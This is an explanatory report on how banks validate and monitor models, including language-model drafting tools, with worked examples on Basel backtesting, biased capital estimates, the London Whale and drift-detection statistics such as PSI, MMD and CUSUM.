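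For performance monitoring, the framework suggests that banks fit their metrics, thresholds and escalation to a system's consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. Monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause material harm. Averages alone can hide such events. Suppose the lender receives 20,000 applications a year and the language model invents an income in one draft out of 2,000. About ten drafts a year would contain an invented income, although 99.95% would be free of this error. A reviewer who reads 200 random drafts a month would have about a 30% chance of finding none in a year, since (1 − 1/2,000)^2,400 ≈ 0.30. The framework also mentions observing a system in real time. For the lender, this could be a program that compares every income in a draft with the figures in the file before an officer sees the draft.

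Independent challenge and internal audit share a component of the assurance pillar. The OCC's general principle is that uses with higher consequences may warrant "more independent validation", and Morrison Foerster reports that the rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. The 2026 guidance also scales validation to materiality. This makes the first materiality ranking very important. If the lender ranks its language model as a low-risk drafting aid, the loan officers who like the tool may end up testing it themselves, and nobody independent will question the ranking. A sensible precaution is to have someone outside the lending department approve the ranking, even when the testing that follows is light.

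The framework guides only OCC examiners, who supervise national banks and federal savings associations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group published its own examination questions, document lists and risk tiers for AI in September. Regulators had begun to ask about AI during routine examinations before these texts appeared, as PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) reported in June. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) described a further increase in scrutiny in October.

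### Where other countries draw the line

CRA calls international approaches to this question "increasingly divergent". They differ partly in how they define a model. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024. Its definition allows a model's output to be qualitative as well as quantitative, so a drafted loan assessment can count as model output. The statement has no exclusion like the one in footnote 3, but it applies only to firms with permission to calculate their capital requirements with internal models, which leaves out many smaller lenders. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, launched the Mills Review in January 2026 to study the long-term effects of AI on retail financial services, which could lead to new rules.

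Canada has moved in the opposite direction from the US. The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published its final guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. E-23 explicitly includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model and refers to "results" rather than quantitative estimates. It also applies to federally regulated insurers and trust companies. In Canada, the lender would probably put both its systems in one inventory and rank them on one scale.

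In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk management for all financial institutions, covering generative AI and agents. The guidelines are separate from bank model risk management but include closely similar steps: an inventory, an assessment of materiality and controls throughout a system's life. In a 2026 letter, the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) criticised point-in-time assurance, which describes a system only as it was on the date of the check.

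Under these approaches, a bank that uses the same language model in several countries might have its Canadian branch treat the model as part of model risk management while its US branch treats it as a technology or supplier risk, with different staff and tests. Bowman, who chairs a committee of the international Financial Stability Board, saw value in more consistent expectations across countries. She said the committee was preparing a report on sound practices for AI and expected a draft for comment in the third quarter of 2026.

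### Does the banking method fit?

Some experts see little need for a new method. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools to make sure that banks' AI systems operate safely. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the FDIC, advises banks to extend the 2011 method to their riskiest AI uses rather than set up new committees and policies. He says the method fits poorly when outputs vary, when the bank did not train the model, and when the supplier updates the model continuously. In those cases, he recommends that the bank write down the gap and the control that compensates for it. The lender might write, for example, that it cannot examine the supplier's training data and therefore tests the language model on its own past applications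 every week.

Others argue that the method suits a different kind of model. According to American Banker, the 2011 guidance assumed that a model had defined inputs, a documented method and a quantitative estimate, and that a bank could fully understand its behaviour in advance. Suppliers now update models continuously, and staff find uses the developers never anticipated, which makes traditional validation before release "nearly impossible". The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) lists five properties that set generative AI apart from earlier banking technology, including machine learning: users can ask it for almost anything in ordinary language, its workings are opaque, new behaviour can emerge, it can carry out actions, and the bank depends on third parties. The Centre concludes that supervisors should focus more on outcomes than on processes.

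Banks understood their older models less well than this argument implies. The lender's scoring model had defined inputs and passed validation, yet it underestimated defaults among the self-employed for more than a year. The 2011 guidance called for ongoing monitoring because validation before release could not show how a model would perform later. Banks have also relied on opaque products from suppliers for decades, buying credit scores without seeing the full formula.

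The objection is much stronger against particular tests. Back-testing needs an output that the bank can compare with a later outcome. A 3% chance of default can be checked this way, at least across many loans, but a two-page assessment contains dozens of statements, and the bank can learn little about the accuracy of each one from whether the borrower repays. An out-of-time test, which uses cases from after the development period, is also difficult when the supplier does not disclose what data the model was trained on. The parts of the method that organise the work carry over more easily. The lender can list its language model, rank it, name its owner, set limits on its use and decide who may switch it off, even with no numerical forecast to check. Much of the disagreement therefore arises because Meghji uses "the method" to mean mainly organising the work, while the critics use it to mean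 mainly validation tests.

Agents also strain how banks organise model oversight. Suppose one agent extracts figures from an applicant's file, another drafts the assessment and a third decides whether to approve a small loan. If each handles 95% of cases correctly, their errors are independent and none corrects an earlier mistake, the chain handles only about 86% of cases correctly (0.95³). The whole process could therefore fail a test with a 95% threshold that each agent passes. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, another opinion article, argues that the old 2011 guidance governed individual models with named owners, whereas agents work in networks where flawed decisions spread. That is a little unfair, because the guidance also told banks to consider how models depend on one another. A bank that lists the three agents separately needs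 a fourth entry for the whole process, with its own owner and test. It also needs faster controls, because a twelve-month back-test finishes too late to stop an agent's payment.

Strict validation also has drawbacks. FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"* reports that the institute, which represents large banks, warned that outdated supervisory frameworks delay AI tools for fraud detection and cybersecurity. Attackers can use a new model as soon as they get it, while a bank may spend months on approval. This is a good reason to let a security team quickly try a tool on its own software, but a weaker reason to relax checks on a tool that affects loan decisions, where a delay of a few weeks usually does the bank little harm and a mistake can keep an applicant from getting a loan.

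The second American Banker article accepts that rigid use of the 2011 guidance slowed careful adoption of language models, but criticizes the agencies for removing the guidance without replacing it. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank monitors its generative AI and who provides effective challenge. In support, it cites a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, that the 2011 guidance was legally a "rule". This finding is weaker support than the article suggests, because the GAO made it under a law on which agency documents must go to Congress for review, and that law's definition of a rule includes texts that do not bind anyone.

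The agencies excluded agentic AI, but state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026). Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap their recent limits on supervisory criticism, because these could obstruct oversight of AI risks.

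The OCC's framework partly addresses this concern by giving examiners a list of things to look for in generative AI and agents, but it does little about enforcement. A large national bank that never monitors its loan-drafting tool breaches neither the April guidance, which excludes the tool, nor the framework, which sets no expectations. As with an unmonitored scoring model, an examiner could probably offer only an observation unless the bank had also broken a law. That exception can matter a great deal in lending, because US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the decision and prohibits discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. These duties apply whether an officer, a scoring model or a language model produced the assessment.

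## Has this way of checking models worked in banks?

A bank's trading desk is the best place to test the method because the bank learns within a day whether a forecast held. The forecast, called value-at-risk (VaR), is the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. If a bank reports a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level, it expects to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. A trading desk produces about 250 results a year, while the lender's scoring model needs a year of repayments for a single back-test.

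### The traffic-light test

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, attached financial consequences to these results in its *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996). Under the framework, supervisors count a bank's exceptions over the latest 250 trading days, and the count puts the bank's model in a green, yellow or red zone. The bank must hold capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) of roughly its ten-day VaR times a multiplier set by the zone.

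| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Chance if the model covers 99% of days | Chance if it covers 98% | Chance if it covers 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Yellow | 3.40 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

The chances follow from the binomial formula. If each day has the same probability p of an exception, independently of other days, the probability of exactly k exceptions is

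P(X = k) = C(250, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(250 − k),

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. A correct model has p = 0.01, so its chance of no exceptions is 0.99^250 ≈ 8.1%. Adding the chances of one, two, three and four exceptions gives 89.2%. A correct model therefore leaves the green zone about 11% of the time through bad luck. A model that covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions on average, yet it stays in the green zone about 44% of the time. These results match the table of probabilities that the Basel Committee published with the test.

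Even a gap of one or two percentage points in coverage matters. If daily results follow a normal distribution, a bank whose VaR covers 98% of days instead of 99% has set it about 12% too low, and one whose VaR covers 97% has set it about 19% too low.

Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. If supervisors raised the alarm at four exceptions, they would wrongly suspect 24% of correct models and still miss 26% of those with 98% coverage. At seven exceptions, they would wrongly suspect only 1.4% of correct models but miss 76% of those with 98% coverage. With 1,000 days of data, an alarm at 15 exceptions would reduce both errors to roughly 10% or less. But 1,000 trading days take four years, and by then the model or the market may have changed.

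The Committee therefore rejected a single pass mark. In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound, which it can do by tracing the exceptions to their causes. Exceptions caused by misreported positions or calculation errors are the most serious, because the model isn't working as its designers intended. An exception caused by an unusual burst of volatility may not require a redesign. In the red zone, supervisors presume that the model is faulty and raise the multiplier automatically.

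The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no check. Suppose the lender's reviewers grade 250 of the language model's drafts each year, and the lender accepts serious errors in 1% of them. If the true rate is 2% and errors are independent, the reviewers will find four or fewer drafts with serious errors about 44% of the time. If the supplier replaces the model halfway through the year, the count will combine results from two models and may not reflect the error rate of either one.

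The January 2023 version of the Committee's *Internal models approach* keeps the thresholds but calls the yellow zone amber. Its multipliers run from 1.5 to 2, so a bank with a model in the red zone must still hold a third more capital than one with a model in the green zone. A day counts as an exception if the bank can't produce the VaR or the profit figure, so the bank gains nothing by losing the data. A lender could copy this rule by counting a week in which nobody graded any drafts as a failed check. The standard also applies the test to individual trading desks, so that good results on one desk don't conceal a bad model on another. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year at the 99% level can no longer use its own model to set its capital.

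Even a simple count of exceptions can be wrong if the bank compares the forecast with the wrong outcome. VaR estimates losses on the positions a bank holds at the end of the day, but the bank's reported profit also includes fees and the results of trading during the day. Suppose the positions lose $10.5 million against a VaR of $10 million while the bank earns $1 million in fees. The reported loss is $9.5 million, so the bank doesn't count an exception. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that a large fraction of US and international banks tested their models against profit figures that included such items, which can let a faulty model pass. The current Basel standard excludes fees from the profit figures that banks use in the test.

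### What happened in 2020

The binomial formula assumes that exceptions are independent, which fails when the whole market changes at once. Banks typically estimate volatility from the past one to three years, so their VaR rises slowly after a shock. Suppose daily price movements suddenly triple in size and follow a normal distribution. A VaR set at 2.33 times the old standard deviation is then only 0.78 times the new one, and the chance of an exception rises from 1% to about 22% a day. A bank could expect nearly five exceptions in a month of 22 trading days, enough to leave the green zone.

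This is roughly what happened in March 2020, when Covid-19 closed much of the world economy and several large banks recorded clusters of exceptions within weeks. Under the normal rules, their multipliers would have risen in the middle of the crisis. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority let banks offset the increase by reducing the capital they held for risks missing from their VaR models. In April 2020, the European Central Bank temporarily lowered another multiplier, which it sets itself, for the same purpose.

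The Basel Committee had anticipated such a case in its 1996 framework. It said that ten exceptions with one common cause may deserve a different response from ten separate incidents, and that a supervisor might simply require the bank to update its model quickly. Supervisors were to make this allowance only in extraordinary circumstances. The pandemic surely qualified, and higher capital requirements could have pushed banks to stop trading when markets most needed buyers. But the relief also removed the penalty just when the models were least accurate. The test had detected the change within weeks, but supervisors still had to decide whether to penalise banks for it.

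Evidence on machine-learning models from the same period is thinner. In August 2020 the Bank of England surveyed 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020), in *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science in UK banking*, reported that model performance had suffered at about nine of them (around 35%). They attributed this to large economic changes, such as rising unemployment, and to arrangements that let borrowers postpone mortgage payments. Banks had to recalibrate traditional models as well as machine-learning ones.

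The survey recorded how large banks thought the effects were, but the banks gave no figures for model accuracy or losses, so the remaining 65% should not count as evidence that most models still worked well. In August the pandemic was only about five months old, so a model that predicted default within twelve months could not yet be fully back-tested on any loan made since the pandemic began. Postponed payments also kept some struggling borrowers out of the default figures. A concept shift could therefore have been under way while a lender's outcome data looked normal.

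The Bank of England's follow-up post, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), concluded that banks needed more continuous monitoring and validation than static testing provides. That seems right, but the survey can't show how much this monitoring and validation would have helped, because it did not compare banks that monitored their models closely with banks that did not.

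### When a bank gains from a low estimate

A shock such as Covid tests whether a model still works when conditions change, but a bank may also have a reason to want a model that underestimates risk. International rules known as Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own estimates of a borrower's probability of default to calculate how much capital they needed, and lower estimates reduced that amount.

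In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied 45 German banks that adopted this approach, using loan records from 2008 to 2012. The study relied on banks moving to the new rules one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved each set of models. The same company could have loans from two banks in the same year, one whose estimate affected its capital and another whose estimate did not yet. Both banks were predicting whether the company would default within a year.

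Banks' estimates of default risk were 22 to 29% lower when those estimates affected how much capital they needed. If a bank whose capital was unaffected put a company's risk at 1%, a bank whose capital was affected would put it at about 0.7 to 0.8%. These comparisons were between estimates for the same company, so safer borrowers don't explain the gap. Across the whole sample, loans under the new rules had an average estimated default probability of 1.8%, against 2.6% for the others, yet they defaulted more often. Banks also charged more interest on them, 8.8% on average against 7.9%, which suggests that they knew these loans were risky. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed roughly €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%.

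This happened even though the banks followed much of the method that the 2011 US guidance describes. Supervisors examined each model before approving it. Banks had to validate approved models every year and adjust them if the estimates did not match actual defaults. The models that set capital ranked borrowers by risk even better than the others did, but their estimates were too low overall, as in the OCC's 1997 scorecard example. A validator who looked mainly at ranking would therefore have approved these models.

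Behn and colleagues found that banks underestimated risk more on loans made in the year after the reform than on loans made in the year before, but found no sign that banks had simply lowered their risk estimates for existing borrowers when the rules changed. They compare the larger underestimate to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for its value. The underestimate was also largest where a lower figure saved the most capital, which is hard to explain by honest mistakes. The study did not compare banks with strong and weak validation teams, so it can't show whether better challenge from those teams would have reduced the bias.

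Some of the results are more favourable to the method. For loans whose estimates did not yet affect capital, the same banks' estimates closely matched actual defaults in 2008 and were slightly too high in later years. The banks could evidently produce reasonable estimates during a recession if they had little to gain from low ones.

Trading risk models show a similar pattern. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected VaR figures and exceptions from the public filings of 16 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a correct 99% model should produce an average of 0.63 exceptions per quarter. The banks' average over the whole period was close to that, at 0.54, but it was 0.09 from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 from 2010 to 2013. The models were too cautious in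 quiet years and too optimistic in the financial crisis, so the long-run average is a poor guide to how they performed during the crisis.

They also found that a fall of one standard deviation in a bank's capital was followed by 1.17 more exceptions in the next quarter, after controlling for lasting differences between banks and for events that affected all banks in a quarter. Banks with little capital may well take more risk, but that alone would not add exceptions, because a correct VaR would rise with the risk. Begley and colleagues estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that a bank with capital one standard deviation lower reported a VaR about 20% too low.

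The design of the penalty helps explain why a bank might underreport its VaR. Call the correct VaR V. An honest bank in the green zone holds capital of 3V, while a bank that reports 0.8V holds only 2.4V. With normally distributed results, the second bank would have about eight exceptions a year, which raises its multiplier to 3.75 and its requirement to 3.75 × 0.8V = 3V. It now holds the correct amount, but it has had the use of the missing 0.6V for months. The Basel Committee chose the multipliers to bring capital back to the right level, and they do not recover the earlier saving. The bank also faces extra scrutiny, which may deter it.

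Begley and colleagues tested the effect of that scrutiny by comparing banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four to eight exceptions in the past three quarters could expect to end the year in the yellow zone anyway, so it had less reason to be careful. These banks averaged 2.38 exceptions in the next quarter, against 0.28 for banks with three or fewer. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because only 24 observations fell in the yellow group and exceptions cluster when markets are volatile, so a bank with several recent ones would probably have more even if it reported honestly. With controls for the bank, the quarter and the bank's capital, the gap shrinks to about one exception. The link with low capital was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is also when supervisors are most tempted to suspend the penalties.

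These studies concern regulatory capital, but a lender may have similar incentives even when capital isn't involved. If the team that runs the language model earns a bonus for keeping the reported error rate below 1%, it may start to grade borderline drafts generously. The people who record errors should therefore have no stake in the reported rate.

### The London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies repay their debts. The bank's chief investment office held the contracts, and the press called the trader behind them the London Whale because the positions were so large. Early that year, when the US guidance on model risk had been in force for nine months, the office's risk was above the bank's limits.

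In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office replaced its value-at-risk (VaR) model. The new model halved the calculated risk overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, which summarizes the later Senate investigation. Any validator should be suspicious when measured risk halves while positions are growing. GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's own task force blamed a series of operational errors in the new model for masking the losses. The model ran partly on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers when the modeller had meant to divide by their average, which made price movements look about half as large as they were. The task force also found that the bank's model reviewers had required only limited back-testing.

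A thorough validation would probably have caught the error in the formula, since anyone who independently recalculated a few days' figures would have got a different answer. The traders had little reason to look for the error, because it let them keep trading.

Other checks did produce warnings. According to Insider Monkey, another of the bank's risk models indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, almost exactly the eventual amount, but a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". Under the 2011 guidance, such a disagreement between models was a reason to investigate. The bank also routinely reported breaches of its risk limits to managers, traders and risk staff. According to a passage of the Senate report quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Senate “Whale” Report Reveals JP Morgan as a Lying, Scheming Rogue Trader* (2013), these breaches were "largely ignored or ended by raising the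 relevant risk limit". When risk under one group of limits reached about 270% of the permitted amount, the head of the office, Ina Drew, agreed to raise them and wrote that she had "no memory of this limit". By 17 April an internal notice recorded a breach of 1,074% that had lasted 71 days.

The monitoring repeatedly raised accurate alarms, but the people who received them could change the threshold instead of the position. The risk staff lacked the standing that effective challenge requires. Outside challenge was also weak. The Los Angeles Times (2013) reported that the Senate investigators criticised the OCC, the bank's supervisor, for failing to discover and properly investigate the trades. The case does not show how often model reviews fail in this way, since reviews that stop a bad model rarely become news.

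### Finding an error and correcting it

Critics of this way of checking models have a strong case. German banks' biased estimates passed supervisors' approval and annual validation, VaR models failed together in the financial crisis, and JPMorgan's losses occurred under the guidance meant to prevent them. The best reply is that people could demonstrate these failures only because banks had recorded their forecasts and somebody later compared them with the outcomes. If the German banks had relied on loan officers' unwritten judgement, they might have underestimated risk just as badly, and researchers would have had no figures to prove it.

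The reply is a convincing defence of keeping records, but a less convincing one of the whole method. In Germany, the underestimate persisted every year from 2008 to 2012, and outside researchers measured it using data the central bank had collected from many lenders. At JPMorgan, the warnings came in time, but managers with the power to act on them set them aside. In both cases, comparing forecasts with results revealed the problem, but the banks failed to correct it. The traffic-light test partly avoids this weakness because a red result has an automatic consequence, but the relief in 2020 shows that even an automatic rule depends on supervisors' willingness to apply it.

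There appears to be no controlled estimate of the losses that the 2011 guidance prevented, or of what banks spent on following it for each dollar saved. Such an estimate is difficult because prevented losses can't be observed directly, and banks seldom publish how many models their validators rejected. The Federal Reserve and the OCC also introduced the guidance for all their banks at once, shortly before new capital rules and stress tests changed the same banks' behaviour. A simple comparison of losses before and after 2011 therefore couldn't separate the effect of the guidance from the effects of those rules and tests.

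Differences in the guidance's timing and scope might allow a better comparison. The FDIC adopted the guidance six years after the other agencies, so researchers could compare how forecast errors developed at similar banks under different supervisors between 2011 and 2017. The 2026 guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, so banks just above and just below that size may begin to differ in how closely they monitor their models. Either study would need the banks' forecasts as well as their losses, and supervisors would probably have to provide them.

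## How can a monitor detect that inputs or outputs have shifted?

A lender waits a year to learn whether a forecast of default was right, but it can immediately compare this month's applications with last year's. According to *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023), banks measure stability because it lets them check a scorecard, to some extent, before the outcomes arrive.

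### The population stability index

The most widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides a variable, such as the credit score, into bins and compares p_i, the share of cases in bin i during the reference period, with q_i, the share now:

PSI = Σ_i (q_i − p_i) · ln(q_i / p_i)

The two factors always have the same sign, so no bin can lower the total. Suppose the lender chose four score bins that each held 25% of applicants in the reference period.

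| Bin | Reference share p | Current share q | (q − p) · ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 25% | 20% | 0.0112 |
| Second | 25% | 22% | 0.0038 |
| Third | 25% | 26% | 0.0004 |
| Highest scores | 25% | 32% | 0.0173 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.033 |

Banks customarily treat a PSI below 0.1 as stable, 0.1 to 0.25 as a moderate change and anything higher as a significant one. The lender's PSI of 0.033 is well below 0.1, so it would count as stable. Whether it could be due to chance depends on the number of applicants, which these thresholds don't account for.

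For small changes, ln(q/p) is close to (q − p)/p, so the PSI is close to Σ (q_i − p_i)²/p_i. This has the same form as the statistic in Pearson's chi-square test. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, use a result they credit to Yurdakul and Naranjo (2020). If nothing has changed, then approximately

PSI ~ χ²_(B−1) · (1/m + 1/n),

where B is the number of bins and m and n are the numbers of cases in the two periods. With 500 cases in each, the last factor is 0.004. Dividing 0.0327 by 0.004 gives 8.2, just above 7.8, the 5% limit for a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom. The shift is borderline significant (p ≈ 0.04). With 50,000 cases in each period, the same shares give 817, and chance is no longer a credible explanation.

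The 0.1 limit therefore has no fixed false-alarm rate. For four equal bins and no shift at all, the formula gives:

| Cases per period | Average PSI | PSI that chance exceeds 5% of the time | Chance that PSI exceeds 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.16 | 17% |
| 500 | 0.012 | 0.031 | about 1 in 65,000 |
| 50,000 | 0.00012 | 0.00031 | practically zero |

With ten bins and 100 cases, the chance that the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.1 without any shift rises to 83%. A small lender that uses a large bank's limit will get constant alarms, while the large bank will miss real changes. The formula is also rough for small samples, and an empty bin makes the PSI undefined. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each period and at least five expected cases in each bin. In their simulations, when the average of a normally distributed variable moved by a quarter of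 a standard deviation, a PSI test at the 5% level detected the change 32% of the time with 200 cases per period and 96% of the time with 1,000.

Replacing the customary limit with a significance test creates the opposite problem at a large bank, because the test flags even tiny shifts. If one percentage point of applicants moves from the top bin to the bottom one, the PSI is only 0.0008, but with 50,000 cases per period p is about 0.0002. du Pisanie and colleagues find rules of thumb hard to justify statistically and significance tests doubtful in very large samples. They propose, among other things, measuring how far the two distributions overlap. In the lender's example, adding the smaller share from each bin gives 20 + 22 + 25 + 25 = 92%, so 8% of applicants would have to change bins to restore the old pattern. It makes sense to report both this figure, which a manager can understand,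 and the chi-square result, which shows whether the shift is more than noise.

Neither figure shows what caused the change. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, a scorecard uses recent credit enquiries as a sign of risk. A new lender looks up everyone's record for its marketing, which adds an enquiry to every file. The PSI jumps, although nobody has become a riskier borrower. They also warn against watching only the average predicted default rate, because one attribute can raise it while another lowers it.

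### Data with many dimensions

The PSI covers one variable at a time, so it can miss a change in how variables combine. Suppose 20% of applicants are self-employed, 20% ask for more than $30,000, and the two are unrelated, so 4% of applicants fall in both groups. If all the large requests later come from the self-employed, that figure rises to 20%. Each variable still splits 20 to 80, so each PSI is zero.

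The problem is worse for text. An analyst can compare application files or drafts by turning each one into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Binning each number separately would lose most of the information, but two kinds of test avoid this by comparing whole lists.

A kernel two-sample test starts from a kernel k, a function that scores how similar two items are. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, a 2022 paper, traces the best-known version, maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), to Gretton and colleagues (2012). *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) gives the formula, which in words is

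MMD² = (average similarity within the old sample) + (average similarity within the new sample) − 2 · (average similarity between the samples).

If the averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, MMD² is 0.12. The analyst can use a permutation test to check whether that is large. She pools the files, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates MMD². After a thousand such splits, the original value is significant at the 5% level if it is larger than 95% of the recalculated ones.

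The other approach is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. In the procedure from *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), the analyst labels old files 0 and new files 1, shuffles them, trains a classifier on one part and measures its accuracy on the rest. If nothing has changed, the classifier can only guess, so its accuracy should be near 50%. According to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022), accuracy on n held-out files then roughly follows a normal distribution with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n). To be significant at the 5% level, accuracy must exceed 52.6% with 1,000 held-out files, or 58.2% with 100.

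*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (2020) proves that a classifier test is equivalent to an MMD test with a particular kernel. A classifier test uses part of the data for training, which makes it a poor choice for small samples. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (2016) points out that an analyst who tunes a kernel must also do so on separate data, or the test is no longer valid. Both tests need more data as the number of dimensions grows. Ramdas, Reddi and Póczós (2014) showed that a fast version of the MMD test becomes certain to detect a shift in the average, at a fixed signal-to-noise ratio, if the number of samples grows faster than the number of dimensions.

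Analysts can reduce the dimensions first. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared methods on several datasets and detected shifts best with two-sample tests on the outputs of an already trained classifier. Classifiers trained to separate old data from new helped more with describing a shift. The lender could train one of these and read the files it most confidently labels "new", which might all be bookkeeping exports. The lender should first remove anything that reveals the date, because a classifier that finds "2026" in the file header will score 100% even when the applicants are the same. The lender also has to keep the same version of the embedding model or recompute the old lists, since lists from different versions are not comparable.

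Simple features of a text can reveal a change in outputs. *You've Changed* (2025) distinguished pairs of language models by applying a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to features such as word count and the share of words longer than six letters. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose 40% of the lender's drafts used to be under 300 words and now 55% are. The gap is then at least 0.15. With 500 drafts in each period, chance alone would produce a gap above 0.086 only 5% of the time, so the drafts have probably changed.

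### Testing every day

All these tests are designed for a single comparison of two samples. If the lender repeats a 5% test daily and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in thirty days is 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%. The lender could bring that chance back to about 5% by lowering each test's level to 0.05/30 ≈ 0.17%. But a test that strict would catch a rise of one standard deviation on only about 3% of days. It would also still judge each day separately, even though a week of slightly high values is stronger evidence of a shift than any one of them.

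The cumulative sum method (CUSUM), which Page published in 1954, adds up evidence of a shift over time. Suppose the language model normally recommends referring 30% of applicants to a senior officer, and the lender wants to notice a lasting rise to 35%. With about 80 drafts a day, the daily share has a standard deviation of roughly 5 percentage points.

1. It sets a slack of half that rise, 2.5 points. Only the part of a day's share above 32.5% counts as evidence of a rise.
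2. Each day it adds the share minus 32.5 to a running total.
3. If the total falls below zero, it resets to zero, so that a long quiet period can't hide a later rise.
4. When the total exceeds a threshold, here 20 points or four standard deviations, someone investigates.

| Day | Share referred | Minus 32.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | −4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 36% | +3.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 33% | +0.5 | 4.0 |
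| 4 | 38% | +5.5 | 9.5 |
| 5 | 31% | −1.5 | 8.0 |
| 6 | 37% | +4.5 | 12.5 |
| 7 | 39% | +6.5 | 19.0 |
| 8 | 36% | +3.5 | 22.5 (alarm) |

No single day was unusual, because the highest share, 39%, was only 1.8 standard deviations above normal. To also detect a fall in referrals, the lender would keep a second running total for shifts below normal.

The threshold sets the trade between false alarms and delay. If days are independent and roughly normal, a standard approximation gives these averages:

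| Rule | Days until a false alarm | Days to detect a rise of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, threshold 3 standard deviations | 120 | 6 |
| CUSUM, threshold 4 | 340 | 8 |
| CUSUM, threshold 5 | 930 | 10 |
| Alarm on any single day above 3 standard deviations | 740 | 44 |

Raising the threshold by one standard deviation delays detection by about two days and makes false alarms nearly three times rarer, which is worthwhile unless two more days of bad drafts would do serious harm. The single-day rule is much slower to detect small, lasting shifts but does better with a sudden large one, so a lender might run both rules.

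*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticizes CUSUM for making very strong assumptions about the data before and after a change, when in practice people rarely know what the change will look like. Even a small error in the baseline can make false alarms much more frequent. If the normal share of referrals is really 31% instead of the assumed 30%, the CUSUM with threshold 4 gives a false alarm about every 100 days instead of every 340.

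### Tests that stay valid at any time

CUSUM also gives a false alarm eventually, however high the threshold. Newer methods limit the chance of ever giving one. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, explain the idea through a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. Applied to the lender's files, it works like this:

1. Each file gets a score for how unusual it is. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), for example, uses the distance from an item's embedding to its nearest neighbour.
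2. The monitor ranks the new file's score against those of reference files. The rank p is the share of reference files with a lower score. If nothing has changed, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
3. Before seeing the file, the gambler picks a bet η between −2 and 2. The file then multiplies the gambler's money by 1 + η(p − 1/2). With η = 1, a rank of 0.9 multiplies it by 1.4 and a rank of 0.3 by 0.8.
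4. The lender investigates if the money ever reaches $20.

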